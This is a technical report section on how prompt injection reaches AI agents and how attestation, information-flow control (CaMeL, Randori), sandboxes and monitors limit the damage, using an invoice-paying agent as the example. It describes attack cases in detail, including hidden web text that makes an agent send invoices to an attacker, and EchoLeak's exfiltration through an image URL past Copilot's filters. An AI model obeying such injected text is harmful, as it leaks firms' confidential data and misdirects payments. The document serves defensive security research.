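The table shows what changes when the firm gives the invoice agent four capabilities in turn.

| Capability | What leaves the TEE | What enters | Whom the firm must now trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only web search | Search terms and the address of every page the agent opens | Pages that anyone may have written | The search company and the owners of the sites |
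| Email | Messages and attachments | Messages from anyone who knows the agent's address | The email provider and each recipient |
| Running code | Whatever the code can reach, if it has network access | Programs written by the model, and packages they download | The packages' publishers and whoever built the code's sandbox |
| Payments | Orders to move money | Confirmations and bank statements | The bank |

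"Read-only" search still sends data out. A web address can contain text, so an agent that opens an address containing an invoice number gives that number to the site's owner. TLS hides the number from the host but not from the site.

With web search, an attacker has to wait for the agent to visit the right page. Email lets the attacker choose when to attack, and it gives the agent an easy way to send out whole documents.

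Payments barely affect confidentiality, since the bank could already see the firm's transactions, but a mistake now costs money that the firm may not get back. Payments also expose the agent to more text from strangers, because someone who sends the firm one cent can usually attach a message, which the agent sees when it reads the bank statement.

An agent that holds private data, reads strangers' text and can send messages may leak the data after a single successful injection. The danger depends on having all three. This agent reads invoices written by outsiders, so hostile text can reach it even without web access. If it had no connection to the outside, that text could corrupt the payment list but couldn't make the agent send the firm's data out.

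### How a prompt injection gets past attestation

Suppose an attacker has added hidden text to a supplier's website, instructing AI agents to confirm the supplier's details by sending a list of open invoices to another address.

1. The invoice agent opens the page to check the supplier, and the measured code adds the page's text to the transcript.
2. The model treats the hidden line as part of its task and returns a tool call that sends the list.
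3. The code receives a correctly formed call that no rule forbids, so it sends the list to the attacker over an encrypted connection.
4. The firm asks for a new attestation document. The measurement is the same as before, the signature is genuine and the nonce is fresh.

The document is accurate, because the published code carries out the model's tool calls, as it did here. Forough and colleagues trace the problem to how agents receive their permissions. Ordinary cloud services check a caller's identity and permissions at each interface, but many of an agent's permissions exist only as sentences in its instructions, and a model can't reliably distinguish those sentences from an attacker's. The TEE also helps hide the theft, because the host sees only an encrypted message to an unfamiliar address.

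In 2025, researchers at Aim Security showed that this can happen in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used assistant that can read an employee's emails and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that the attacker only had to send the employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot about something confidential, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal files and followed the email's instructions. It put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software fetched the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

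The attack got past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions, a second filter that removed outside links, and a list of domains from which images could load. The list failed because it permitted an address belonging to a Microsoft Teams service, which would fetch other addresses on request and so passed the data on.

Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its servers in May, and both companies published it in June. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Reddy and Gujral worked from public reports and did not reproduce the attack. A TEE around Copilot would not have stopped the attack, because the data got out through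 Copilot's own answer.

A related attack, ShadowLeak, targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when a user had connected it to Gmail. The attacker hid instructions in an email for the tool to find sensitive messages and visit a web address that included their contents. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the researchers who discovered the attack reported that it succeeded in all their repeated tests. The request came from the service's own servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might not record it. A firm whose agent runs on a rented server might also have no record of such requests. The measured code can reduce this risk by sending the firm a log of every outgoing request.

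### How often injections succeed

Recent models resist prompt injections much better than older ones, but none of the tests below found an immune model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models released in 2025 or earlier. To succeed in most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it in its final answer. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

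The researchers call these figures an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because contestants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. A real attacker would rarely know that much. But the rates are per attempt, and successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts. At 0.5% per attempt, an attacker who made 200 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

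Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) that attacks from the competition succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They then built an automated attacker from groups of cooperating AI agents. It succeeded against models that had looked robust, and it did better when a more capable model ran it. The open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash resisted poorly.

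That experiment may overstate the danger for two reasons. The attacker's goals were harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, which a model has less reason to refuse than a theft, and the researchers switched off the separate defences that Google runs around Gemini. They reply that an attacker could combine several harmless steps into a harmful result, and that they wanted to test whether a model follows the right person's instructions, not whether it recognises a crime.

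Results also depend on the kind of attack. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested models on compliance documents containing injected text. On average, attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5 and 55.8% against the older GPT-4o. Against Claude Sonnet 5, attempts to steal data succeeded 2% of the time and three other kinds of attack succeeded 5% of the time or less, so at least one remaining kind must have succeeded much more often.

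An injection can do more when the agent can run commands on a computer. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 40 tasks of this kind, with hostile text in places such as files, file names and program output. Attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average, and between 3.2% and 41.9% depending on the model. The average is a poor guide to current products because the models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4. No model's explicit refusal rate exceeded 1%, so a user can't count on the agent to say it has noticed an attack.

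The user's wording also affects how often attacks succeed. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates attacks adapted to their target. On banking tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, they succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action to the agent, and 13.9% when the user specified the task fully. "Deal with this supplier's email" is therefore riskier than "tell me the due date in this supplier's email".

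### Rules that belong in the measured code

Many developers try to detect injected text before the model reads it, but this can make the agent much less useful. In *AutoDojo*'s tests of DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a filter called PIGuard stopped every attack from a fixed set, but the agent completed only 54.4% of ordinary tasks, down from 89.5%. Adapted attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time overall and 13.2% on banking tasks.

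Nguyen and colleagues compared defences on a set of cases where attacks had often worked. Filters designed for chatbots reduced the attacks' success rate only from 58.2% to about 44%. Stronger warnings in the agent's instructions reduced it to 14.3%, though some models then did worse at their ordinary work.

Fixed rules don't have to recognise an attack. They limit what the agent can do, whatever the model asks for.

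**Permitted destinations.** The measured code can refuse to connect to any server that isn't on a short list. In the example above, the model would still have generated the request to send the invoices to the attacker, but the code would have blocked the connection. Such a list is harder to arrange for an agent that browses freely, because the attacker may own one of the sites it visits. The firm could restrict browsing to its suppliers' known sites, or have the agent read copies of pages that the search company has already stored.

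EchoLeak shows that a permitted server can pass data on to one that isn't permitted. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an agent may send email, an injected instruction can make it put sensitive data into a plausible message. The list of permitted destinations therefore has to cover email recipients as well as servers. Even then, the agent could send one supplier's prices to a competing supplier, unless the code also restricts what each message may contain.

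**Payment limits.** The approved accounts and weekly cap described earlier limit the loss from an injection as well as from a dishonest model provider. They work only if the agent can't change them. If the model has a tool for adding suppliers, an injection can make it add the attacker's account and then send money there. A person at the firm should add new accounts, through a channel the agent can't write to.

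**The measured code can keep credentials out of the transcript.** The model needs to name the supplier and the amount, but it doesn't need the bank key. The measured code can add the key to the request after the model returns its tool call. Because the key is never in the transcript, an injection can't make the model reveal it. An injection can still make the agent use the key, so the firm should ask the bank for a key that can pay only approved accounts.

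### Tracking where each value came from

A list of allowed destinations doesn't stop an attacker who changes the amount in a legitimate payment. Information-flow control addresses this by recording the origin of every piece of data and checking that origin before the agent acts. The best-known design for agents is CaMeL, from Google DeepMind. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works.

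1. A planning model reads the user's request, which CaMeL treats as trustworthy. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python, without having seen any outside text.
2. An interpreter, which is an ordinary program, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs a fact from outside text, such as the total on an invoice, a quarantined model reads the text and returns the value. This model has no tools.
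4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written by the developer inspects the labels and allows or blocks the call.

The hidden line on the supplier's page might still mislead the quarantined model. But the model can't send anything or change the plan, so the worst it can do is return a false value. The labels are meant to catch that value before it reaches a payment.

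Nikolaou and colleagues write a rule for payments as

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point in every possible run", and "tainted" means a value came from an untrusted source. Under this rule, whenever the agent sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount may come from untrusted text. CaMeL checks its policies at each tool call, while CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan before the agent calls any tool. If the plan could break a rule, the planning model receives an example of how and tries to repair the plan. The check simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

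Applied strictly, the payment rule would stop the invoice agent from paying any invoice, because the recipient and amount come from a document the supplier wrote. One solution is to take only an order number from the invoice and look up the account and amount in the firm's own purchase records. A false invoice could then make the agent pay a genuine order early, but couldn't redirect the money or increase the amount. The order number is still untrusted, so the developer has to write an exception that lets the agent use it for this lookup.

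In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on the banking tasks from AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for agents that use tools. The 16 tasks and nine attacks make 144 combinations. In 97 of them, the attack needs an action that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, so separating the planner from outside text is generally enough to stop it. The other 47 are harder to stop because the plan already contains a step that the attacker can misuse. The invoice agent always faces this harder kind, since every plan it makes includes a payment.

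With CaMeL's policies on, none of the attacks in the completed runs succeeded, but the agent finished only 18 of 48 ordinary runs (37.5%). That was about half as many as with the policies off, when some attacks succeeded. The policies ruled out many legitimate tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file.

Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, which lets the plan mark a particular untrusted value as acceptable for a particular use. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without policies, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. In both runs, the user had told the agent to read a file and follow the payment instructions in it, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tracking where data came from can't solve this case, because the user asked the agent to follow a document that an outsider could change. Similarly, if the firm tells its agent to "pay whatever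 the supplier's latest letter says", the supplier controls the payment.

Some attacks present false data instead of false instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes emails whose text the model mistakes for the mail system's own record of the sender. A stranger's email confirming new bank details could then appear to come from the firm's finance director. Against leading defences for agents, injected instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, while false data succeeded up to 50% of the time. Most existing defences separate instructions from data, so they don't stop the model from treating an outsider's text as trusted data. For the sender's name, ordinary code can read the field from the mail system without using the model.

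Garby and colleagues show that CaMeL's tracking can miss information that a program reveals by skipping a step. In a simplified version of their example, a plan sets a marker to "rich" and changes it to "poor" only if the account balance is low. When the balance is high, the plan skips the change, so CaMeL never labels the marker as secret. If the plan then emails an outsider only when the marker is "rich", the email reveals that the balance is high. Randori's interpreter comes with a machine-checked proof that rules out this kind of leak, except where the plan has marked a value as acceptable. The proof covers the interpreter, but the developer still has to label the sources correctly.

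### What attestation adds to these rules

If the host deletes the payment cap or adds its own address to the permitted list, the measurement no longer matches and the firm's key server withholds the bank credentials. Other parties can also check the rules, so a supplier could refuse to share its price list unless the agent's code limits where the list can go, and a bank could require a payment cap before it accepts an agent's orders.

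Attestation covers only rules in the measurement. If the measurement included a list of suppliers that changes every week, each change would require a new version of the agent. The measured code can instead contain the firm's public key and accept only lists that the firm has signed. It should also check with the firm at each start which list is current, so that the host can't supply an old one that includes a supplier the firm has since removed.

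The firm also has to judge whether the rules are good enough. If Copilot had run in a TEE, attestation could have confirmed that Microsoft's list of permitted domains was in force, but that list included the service that passed the data on.

### Code that the model writes

The measurement describes the program the TEE loaded at launch. Suppose the model writes a short script to compare a supplier's spreadsheet with the firm's records, and the agent runs it inside the same confidential virtual machine. Nobody has measured or reviewed this script, and hostile text in the spreadsheet may have influenced what the model wrote.

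If the script has the same privileges as the orchestration code, it can override every rule described above. It can read the bank key from memory, raise the payment cap or connect to a server that isn't on the list. It may also be able to request an attestation document and choose the report data, including the attacker's public key. The document would be genuine and contain the expected measurement, so a firm that relied on it could encrypt its next set of secrets with that key. The attacker would get the same result as with the forged documents described earlier, without attacking the hardware.

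Jin and colleagues suggested closing the same gap in proof-of-guardrail by accepting only text that can't run as code. An agent whose job includes writing and running programs can't use that fix.

The TEE offers little help here. Forough and colleagues note that TDX only weakly separates programs inside one confidential virtual machine. They also cite a test in which more than 75% of hostile commands ran successfully on agents without a sandbox. Many of the attacks that Nguyen and colleagues tested target resources such an agent can reach, including access keys, administrator accounts and the sources it installs packages from.

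One safeguard is to restrict the language in which the model can write code. CaMeL also runs model-written code, but its interpreter accepts only a limited form of Python and makes every tool call itself, so the code has no direct access to keys or the network. The interpreter can be part of the measured program. Restricting the language works for plans that mostly call tools, but is less suitable for data analysis that needs ordinary software packages.

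Even restricted code can let an attacker's text determine which tools an agent uses. In one AgentDojo task, the agent must read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two of Garby and colleagues' trials with CaMeL's policies off, the planning model, which had never read the file, wrote a loop that could carry out whatever action the file named.

To run general code, the firm needs a separate sandbox that has no bank key, no network connection and no way to request attestation documents. The measured code gives the sandbox only the data needed for one calculation and deletes the sandbox afterwards. It treats the result as untrusted, so a number from the sandbox can't raise a payment above the cap. A hostile script could still return a wrong answer or waste computing time, but it couldn't send the data anywhere.

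The sandbox is safest in its own virtual machine, because a flaw in a shared operating system could let the script reach the orchestration code. The spreadsheet is confidential too, so the sandbox also has to run in a TEE that protects it from the host. The firm then has to verify two TEEs and check that the agent sends its data to the right one.

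## Attesting an agent made of many parts

The sandbox is a second TEE for the firm to verify, and an agent can depend on many more parts that other companies run. Suppose the invoice agent's model runs on one company's confidential GPU, with an adapter the firm trained on its own invoices. The agent keeps its long-term memory in another company's database, looks up suppliers through an outside tool server, and asks a credit agency's agent whether new suppliers are genuine. Each of these parts can affect which invoices the agent pays.

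An attestation document covers only one TEE, and hashes of the replies the invoice agent received don't show which programs produced those replies. The developer can't simply put everything into one measured image, because the parts have different owners, who update them at different times and may keep their code or weights secret. The firm therefore needs evidence about each part and about the links between parts.

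### A chain of three components

Suppose a new supplier sends an invoice. The invoice agent asks the credit agency's agent (the checking agent) for the supplier's bank account. The checking agent queries a register of business accounts through a tool server, has a language model read the entry, and sends back an answer. The checking agent, the tool server and the model each run in a TEE on a different company's machines.

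| Link | What the receiver has to check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tool server to checking agent | The server's measurement, the checking agent's nonce, and a hash of the question and the register entry | The server may put an outdated entry in a fresh document |
| Checking agent to invoice agent | The checking agent's measurement, its model and instructions, the invoice agent's nonce, and a hash of the question and answer | The checking agent may reuse an old entry, or its model may misreport a new one |
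| Invoice agent to firm | The invoice agent's measurement, the firm's nonce, and a hash of the request and payment list | The document doesn't cover the other two components unless the agent adds their evidence |

If each component checks only its neighbour, the firm can't tell how old the register entry is. The checking agent can answer a request with today's nonce but use an entry it saved before the supplier changed banks. The invoice agent also can't verify the entry's origin once the model has rewritten it, because the tool server signed a hash of the original entry, which can't be matched to a sentence such as "the account is confirmed".

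One remedy is to pass the evidence along the chain. Let n be the firm's nonce, q_B the question to the checking agent, and q_C the question to the tool server. The components derive the other nonces from the firm's:

n_B = Hash(n, q_B)

n_C = Hash(n_B, q_C)

Nobody can compute these values before the firm chooses n. The tool server puts n_C and a hash of its reply in its attestation document, E_C. The checking agent then puts the following value in its own report data, where r_B is its answer:

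d_B = Hash(n_B, q_B, r_B, E_C)

The invoice agent likewise includes the checking agent's document in its own. The firm receives all the documents and messages and recomputes the hashes, which lets it confirm that the hardware signed each document after the firm's request.

If the credit agency does not want the firm to read its messages to the register, the invoice agent's measured code can check the other documents for the firm. That code then needs a list of acceptable measurements, which changes whenever the agency updates its software.

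Even a complete chain doesn't prove that the checking agent's model reported the entry correctly, so ordinary code should copy the account number straight from the signed entry. As in VET's composition theorem, the combined evidence is secure only against attackers that every link resists.

### Omega: several agents in one confidential virtual machine

Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, shorten the chain by putting most of it on one machine. Their system, Omega, runs several agents and their model in a single AMD SEV-SNP virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100 attached. The design uses three of SEV-SNP's privilege levels to separate the software:

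- The highest level holds a small monitor, which measures the other software as it starts.
- The middle level holds the platform, which starts agents, checks their messages, and manages storage and the GPU.
- The lowest level holds the agents and the model, each in its own memory. An agent has no direct network access, so all its messages go through the platform.

The user checks the platform once and then receives a shorter report with each result.

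1. At startup, the hardware measures the monitor, and the monitor's virtual security chip records measurements of the firmware and platform. The platform also checks the GPU's attestation document.
2. The user sends a nonce. Omega returns an attestation document whose report data covers the nonce, the GPU's document and a public key, which the two sides use to set up an encrypted channel.
3. The user submits a task with a new nonce and a set of rules. Omega fetches the application from a registry and measures its agents, model, adapters and built-in rules.
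4. When the task ends, Omega measures the request, the user's rules and the result. It combines these hashes with the ones it stored in step 3.

Bodea and colleagues call this differential attestation, because step 4 measures only what is new. They used the automated prover Tamarin to verify that if a user accepts the final report, the result came from a genuine Omega instance with the required configuration. The proof assumes that the hardware's attestation works correctly, so it doesn't cover the forged documents described earlier. The design also leaves physical attacks out of scope.

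Omega's rules can restrict which servers and agents an agent contacts, which functions it calls, with what arguments and how often. They can also require the user's approval. Such rules could enforce the invoice agent's payment limits. The platform checks every tool call and every message between agents, and the agents can't reach the code that does this.

The platform records calls, rule decisions and results in a log that reveals later changes, and returns the relevant part with each result. The agents' long-term memory uses a similar log. Omega encrypts each entry and uses a counter like the one described earlier to detect an old copy. This protects the memory from the company that stores it, but it doesn't stop an agent from saving a false message that someone sent it. Attackers manipulated the Spore.fun agent this way.

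### Omega's speed and its missing barrier

Bodea and colleagues tested Omega on a server with two 96-core AMD processors and an H100. The agents used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to carry out tasks from WebArena, a benchmark that uses working copies of common types of website. The table compares Omega with giving each agent its own confidential virtual machine or container. A container is a lighter form of separation that doesn't protect against the host.

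| | Omega compared with one confidential virtual machine per agent | Omega compared with one container per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each step of a task | 5 to 20% less | 36% more on average |
| Time to start an agent | 181 times shorter (about 0.1 seconds instead of 18) | 3.3 times longer |
| Memory | About a tenth as much | 1.54 GiB more |

Messages between agents were 3 to 7.4 times faster than with separate confidential virtual machines. The paper's introduction claims a more than tenfold improvement, which these measurements don't support.

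Attestation took 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for an agent. Omega can reuse those results, so a later request adds only about 0.2 seconds to measure its input and output. The task times in the table don't include any of this time.

The prototype also lacked the separation by privilege level and the measured startup. The paper estimates from a separate test that switching between levels would add at most 0.03% to a task's time. That makes the speed figures plausible, but the experiments provide no evidence that the separation would contain a compromised agent.

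The researchers tested the prototype's rules by trying five kinds of injected instruction on an agent using the open-weight model GPT OSS 120B. The attacks succeeded 90 to 100% of the time without the rules and never with them. Checking a rule took about 40 milliseconds, less than 2.5% of the time a model call took.

This is a favourable test, because the researchers wrote a rule for each attack and used imitation tools. In one attack, the injected text told the agent to add $1,000 to every transfer. The rule asked the user to approve each transfer, so the attack fails only if the user notices the wrong amount. Blocking the attacks only partly restored the agent's usefulness. The agent made the correct tool call in 99% of normal cases, 71.2% after an injection without the rules, and 81% after an injection with them.

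### Tool servers that can't prove what they run

Omega requires outside tools to be measured before an agent relies on them, but most can't provide the evidence. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) distinguishes local tool servers, which share the agent's trust boundary, from remote ones, which need the same protection as any other web service. If a local server runs in the agent's TEE, the agent's measurement can cover it, but a remote server needs its own attestation.

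*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) proposes that servers publish an attestation document at a standard web address. It notes that today's public servers publish none, so its software relies on a locally signed description of each server.

*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) identifies three weaknesses in MCP itself. Servers declare their own capabilities, and nobody verifies them. A server can send the model a prompt that looks as if the user wrote it. A reply from one server can also make the agent misuse another. For example, a malicious currency converter could tell the invoice agent to send invoices through the agent's email server.

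The AttestMCP extension gives each server a certificate that lists its permitted capabilities. Servers authenticate every message and add a nonce and a timestamp to prevent replay. The agent's software labels prompts that come from a server and asks the user before it passes data from one server to another.

"Attestation" has a weaker meaning here than it does elsewhere in work on trusted execution environments. Before issuing a certificate, an authority checks that the applicant controls a web domain or a software publishing account. The certificate therefore identifies the publisher but gives no evidence about the code the server runs. If an attacker breaks into an honest publisher's server, the certificate stays valid until the authority revokes it.

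AttestMCP reduced the success rate from 52.8% to 12.4% across 847 attack scenarios with five tool servers and three models from 2024. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per message, or 2.4 once the software had stored the server's certificate. Most of the remaining successful attacks used hostile text in content the agent had legitimately retrieved.

The result for attacks that spread between servers is less convincing. In a separate comparison, asking the user before data moved between servers let 31.7% of these attacks succeed, and the agent completed 87.4% of its tasks. Blocking all such movement lowered the attack success rate to 8.7% and the task completion rate to 61.8%. AttestMCP asks the user by default, yet its reported attack success rate is also 8.7%. Maloyan and Namiot don't explain this discrepancy, so their results don't establish that AttestMCP combines the lower attack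 rate with the higher completion rate.

Maloyan and Namiot also assumed in their tests that users read each approval request carefully, though they warn that people may click "Allow" out of habit. They didn't test attacks designed to get past AttestMCP.

### AgenTEE: a separate virtual machine for each part

*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach to Omega by putting the agent, the model and each outside company's application in separate confidential virtual machines. It is designed for phones and other personal devices, and uses Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), a counterpart to TDX and SEV-SNP for Arm processors.

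Each virtual machine starts from a public image. The company that owns the component sends its model weights, prompts or private code only after attestation, as with the invoice agent's bank credentials. The virtual machines also attest to each other before they exchange data through shared memory that the device's operating system can't read.

This arrangement protects the companies more than the user. A model's developer can run secret weights on a phone without trusting its owner, the agent's developer or other apps. But the user types requests into an ordinary app, so malware that controls the phone's operating system could still read them.

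No hardware with CCA was on sale when the researchers built AgenTEE, so they used a prototype of the architecture on a small computer board. They ran a chatbot and a travel planner with two small models. The extra isolation made answers at most 5.14% slower than when the agent and the model ran as ordinary programs. With the larger model, which has a billion parameters, the chatbot took 290 seconds to answer instead of 278.

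Those times are much too long for practical use, but they come from a slow board with no graphics acceleration, and the researchers expect phones to be faster. The percentage might then rise, because passing messages would take up a larger share of a shorter wait. The tests also measured only traffic between the agent and the model, not the overhead of connecting several companies' applications.

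### One large boundary or many small ones

A developer who wants to combine these pieces has no standard design to follow. In May 2026, Forough and colleagues concluded that several hardware mechanisms appear mature enough for targeted use, but that "no broadly established end-to-end framework" yet joins them for production agents. The limits of the prototypes described here support that conclusion. The three researchers, who also worked on AgenTEE and so know its state well, list compound attestation (attestation across a chain of agents) among six open problems.

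Developers therefore have to decide for themselves where to draw the boundaries. With one large boundary, as in Omega, the user verifies a single platform, and the agents can exchange messages through shared memory. But Omega's platform includes Linux and a rule-checking program, and a serious flaw in either could expose every agent's data.

Small boundaries limit what an intruder gets from breaking into one part. For example, a flaw in the invoice agent's PDF library doesn't expose a bank key in another virtual machine. Each part can still contain a lot of code. AgenTEE relies on about 27,000 lines of Arm's management software instead of a hypervisor with about 300,000, but each of its virtual machines runs its own copy of Linux.

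The number of links also grows quickly. Five components can have up to ten direct links, which require 20 checks if both ends of each link verify each other. When one component is updated, the other four need its new measurement. In Omega, each component only has to communicate with the platform.

Adding boundaries also doesn't necessarily make the result harder to falsify. With one stolen attestation key, an attacker could imitate every Intel component in the chain. Using chips from different vendors would stop one key from working everywhere, but a false answer from a single component may still cause a wrong payment.

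For the invoice agent, a reasonable compromise is to separate the parts whose failures would do the most damage. A small virtual machine could hold the bank key, the payment cap and the list of approved accounts, and make the payments. A larger one could hold the agent, its memory and its document software, and send the small one a request for each payment. The firm would have one extra link to verify, but an attacker who took over the larger machine still couldn't exceed the cap.

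### Checking an agent's actions against its task

An agent can pass every check on its code while doing something its user never asked for. Two proposals from November 2026 therefore check agents' actions as well as their code.

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS, a system for shared research computers that is unrelated to the attested router of the same name. Before an agent starts, the system turns the agent's task into a list of permitted files, servers, tools and amounts of data. The user can write the list, choose a template, or have a language model derive it from the task description.

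A monitor in the operating system records the files the agent opens, the programs it starts and the connections it makes. Once a second, it sends a signed report to a central verifier, which compares the report with the list. The verifier also looks for agents that pass data to each other through shared files. If it finds a violation, the system can slow the agent, cut off its access to files, or stop it.

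The researchers built the monitor and verifier and ran them on one server. They tried four attacks three times each, and the system detected each of the 12 attempts after about half a second. By then, the agents had sent out between 50 and 519 bytes in a typical run, which could be enough to contain a password.

The broader results come from scripted simulations, in which the system outperformed four other defences, slowed a mixed workload by about 4% with 500 agents, and raised no false alarms in 42 harmless actions. Even if those actions were typical, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about 7%.

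*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) covers agents that work for different organisations. Each organisation issues its agents identity tokens, which can list their approved model and tools and a hash of their instructions. An agent sends a signed report of its current configuration with each request, so the receiving organisation can compare it with the token. Each tool call is also checked against separate rules, for example to stop one organisation's agent from changing another's records.

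These ideas were tested in a simulation of eight organisations that ran as a single program. Across 14 kinds of attack, the share of attacks that failed rose from 43% to 84%. The improvement was clearest where an exact comparison was enough to detect the attack.

| Attack | Stopped without ATI | Stopped with ATI |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the agent's model | 0% | 100% |
| Altering the agent's instructions | 27% | 100% |
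| Changing another organisation's records | 15% | 71% |
| Prompt injection | 51% | 52% |

Nguyen and Husain have also released software that organisations can install, but the results come from the simulation, where the program compared configurations internally and no organisation had to rely on a report from another's computer. The program also checked only the first agent that a request reached. In the chain described earlier, it would have checked the invoice agent but accepted the checking agent's configuration without verifying it.

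Neither system uses a TEE, so both require trust in whoever controls the computer. In ATI, the agent's host produces the configuration report, so it can report the approved model while running a different one. Li and colleagues assume that whoever manages the research computer is trustworthy.

Moving the invoice agent into a confidential virtual machine would hide its activity from a monitor in the host's operating system. The monitor would have to run inside the virtual machine as part of the measured code, where the agent can't switch it off, and send signed reports to the firm. It should also check payments before the agent makes them, as Omega's rules do, because the firm may not be able to recover the money even if the monitor raises an alarm half a second later.
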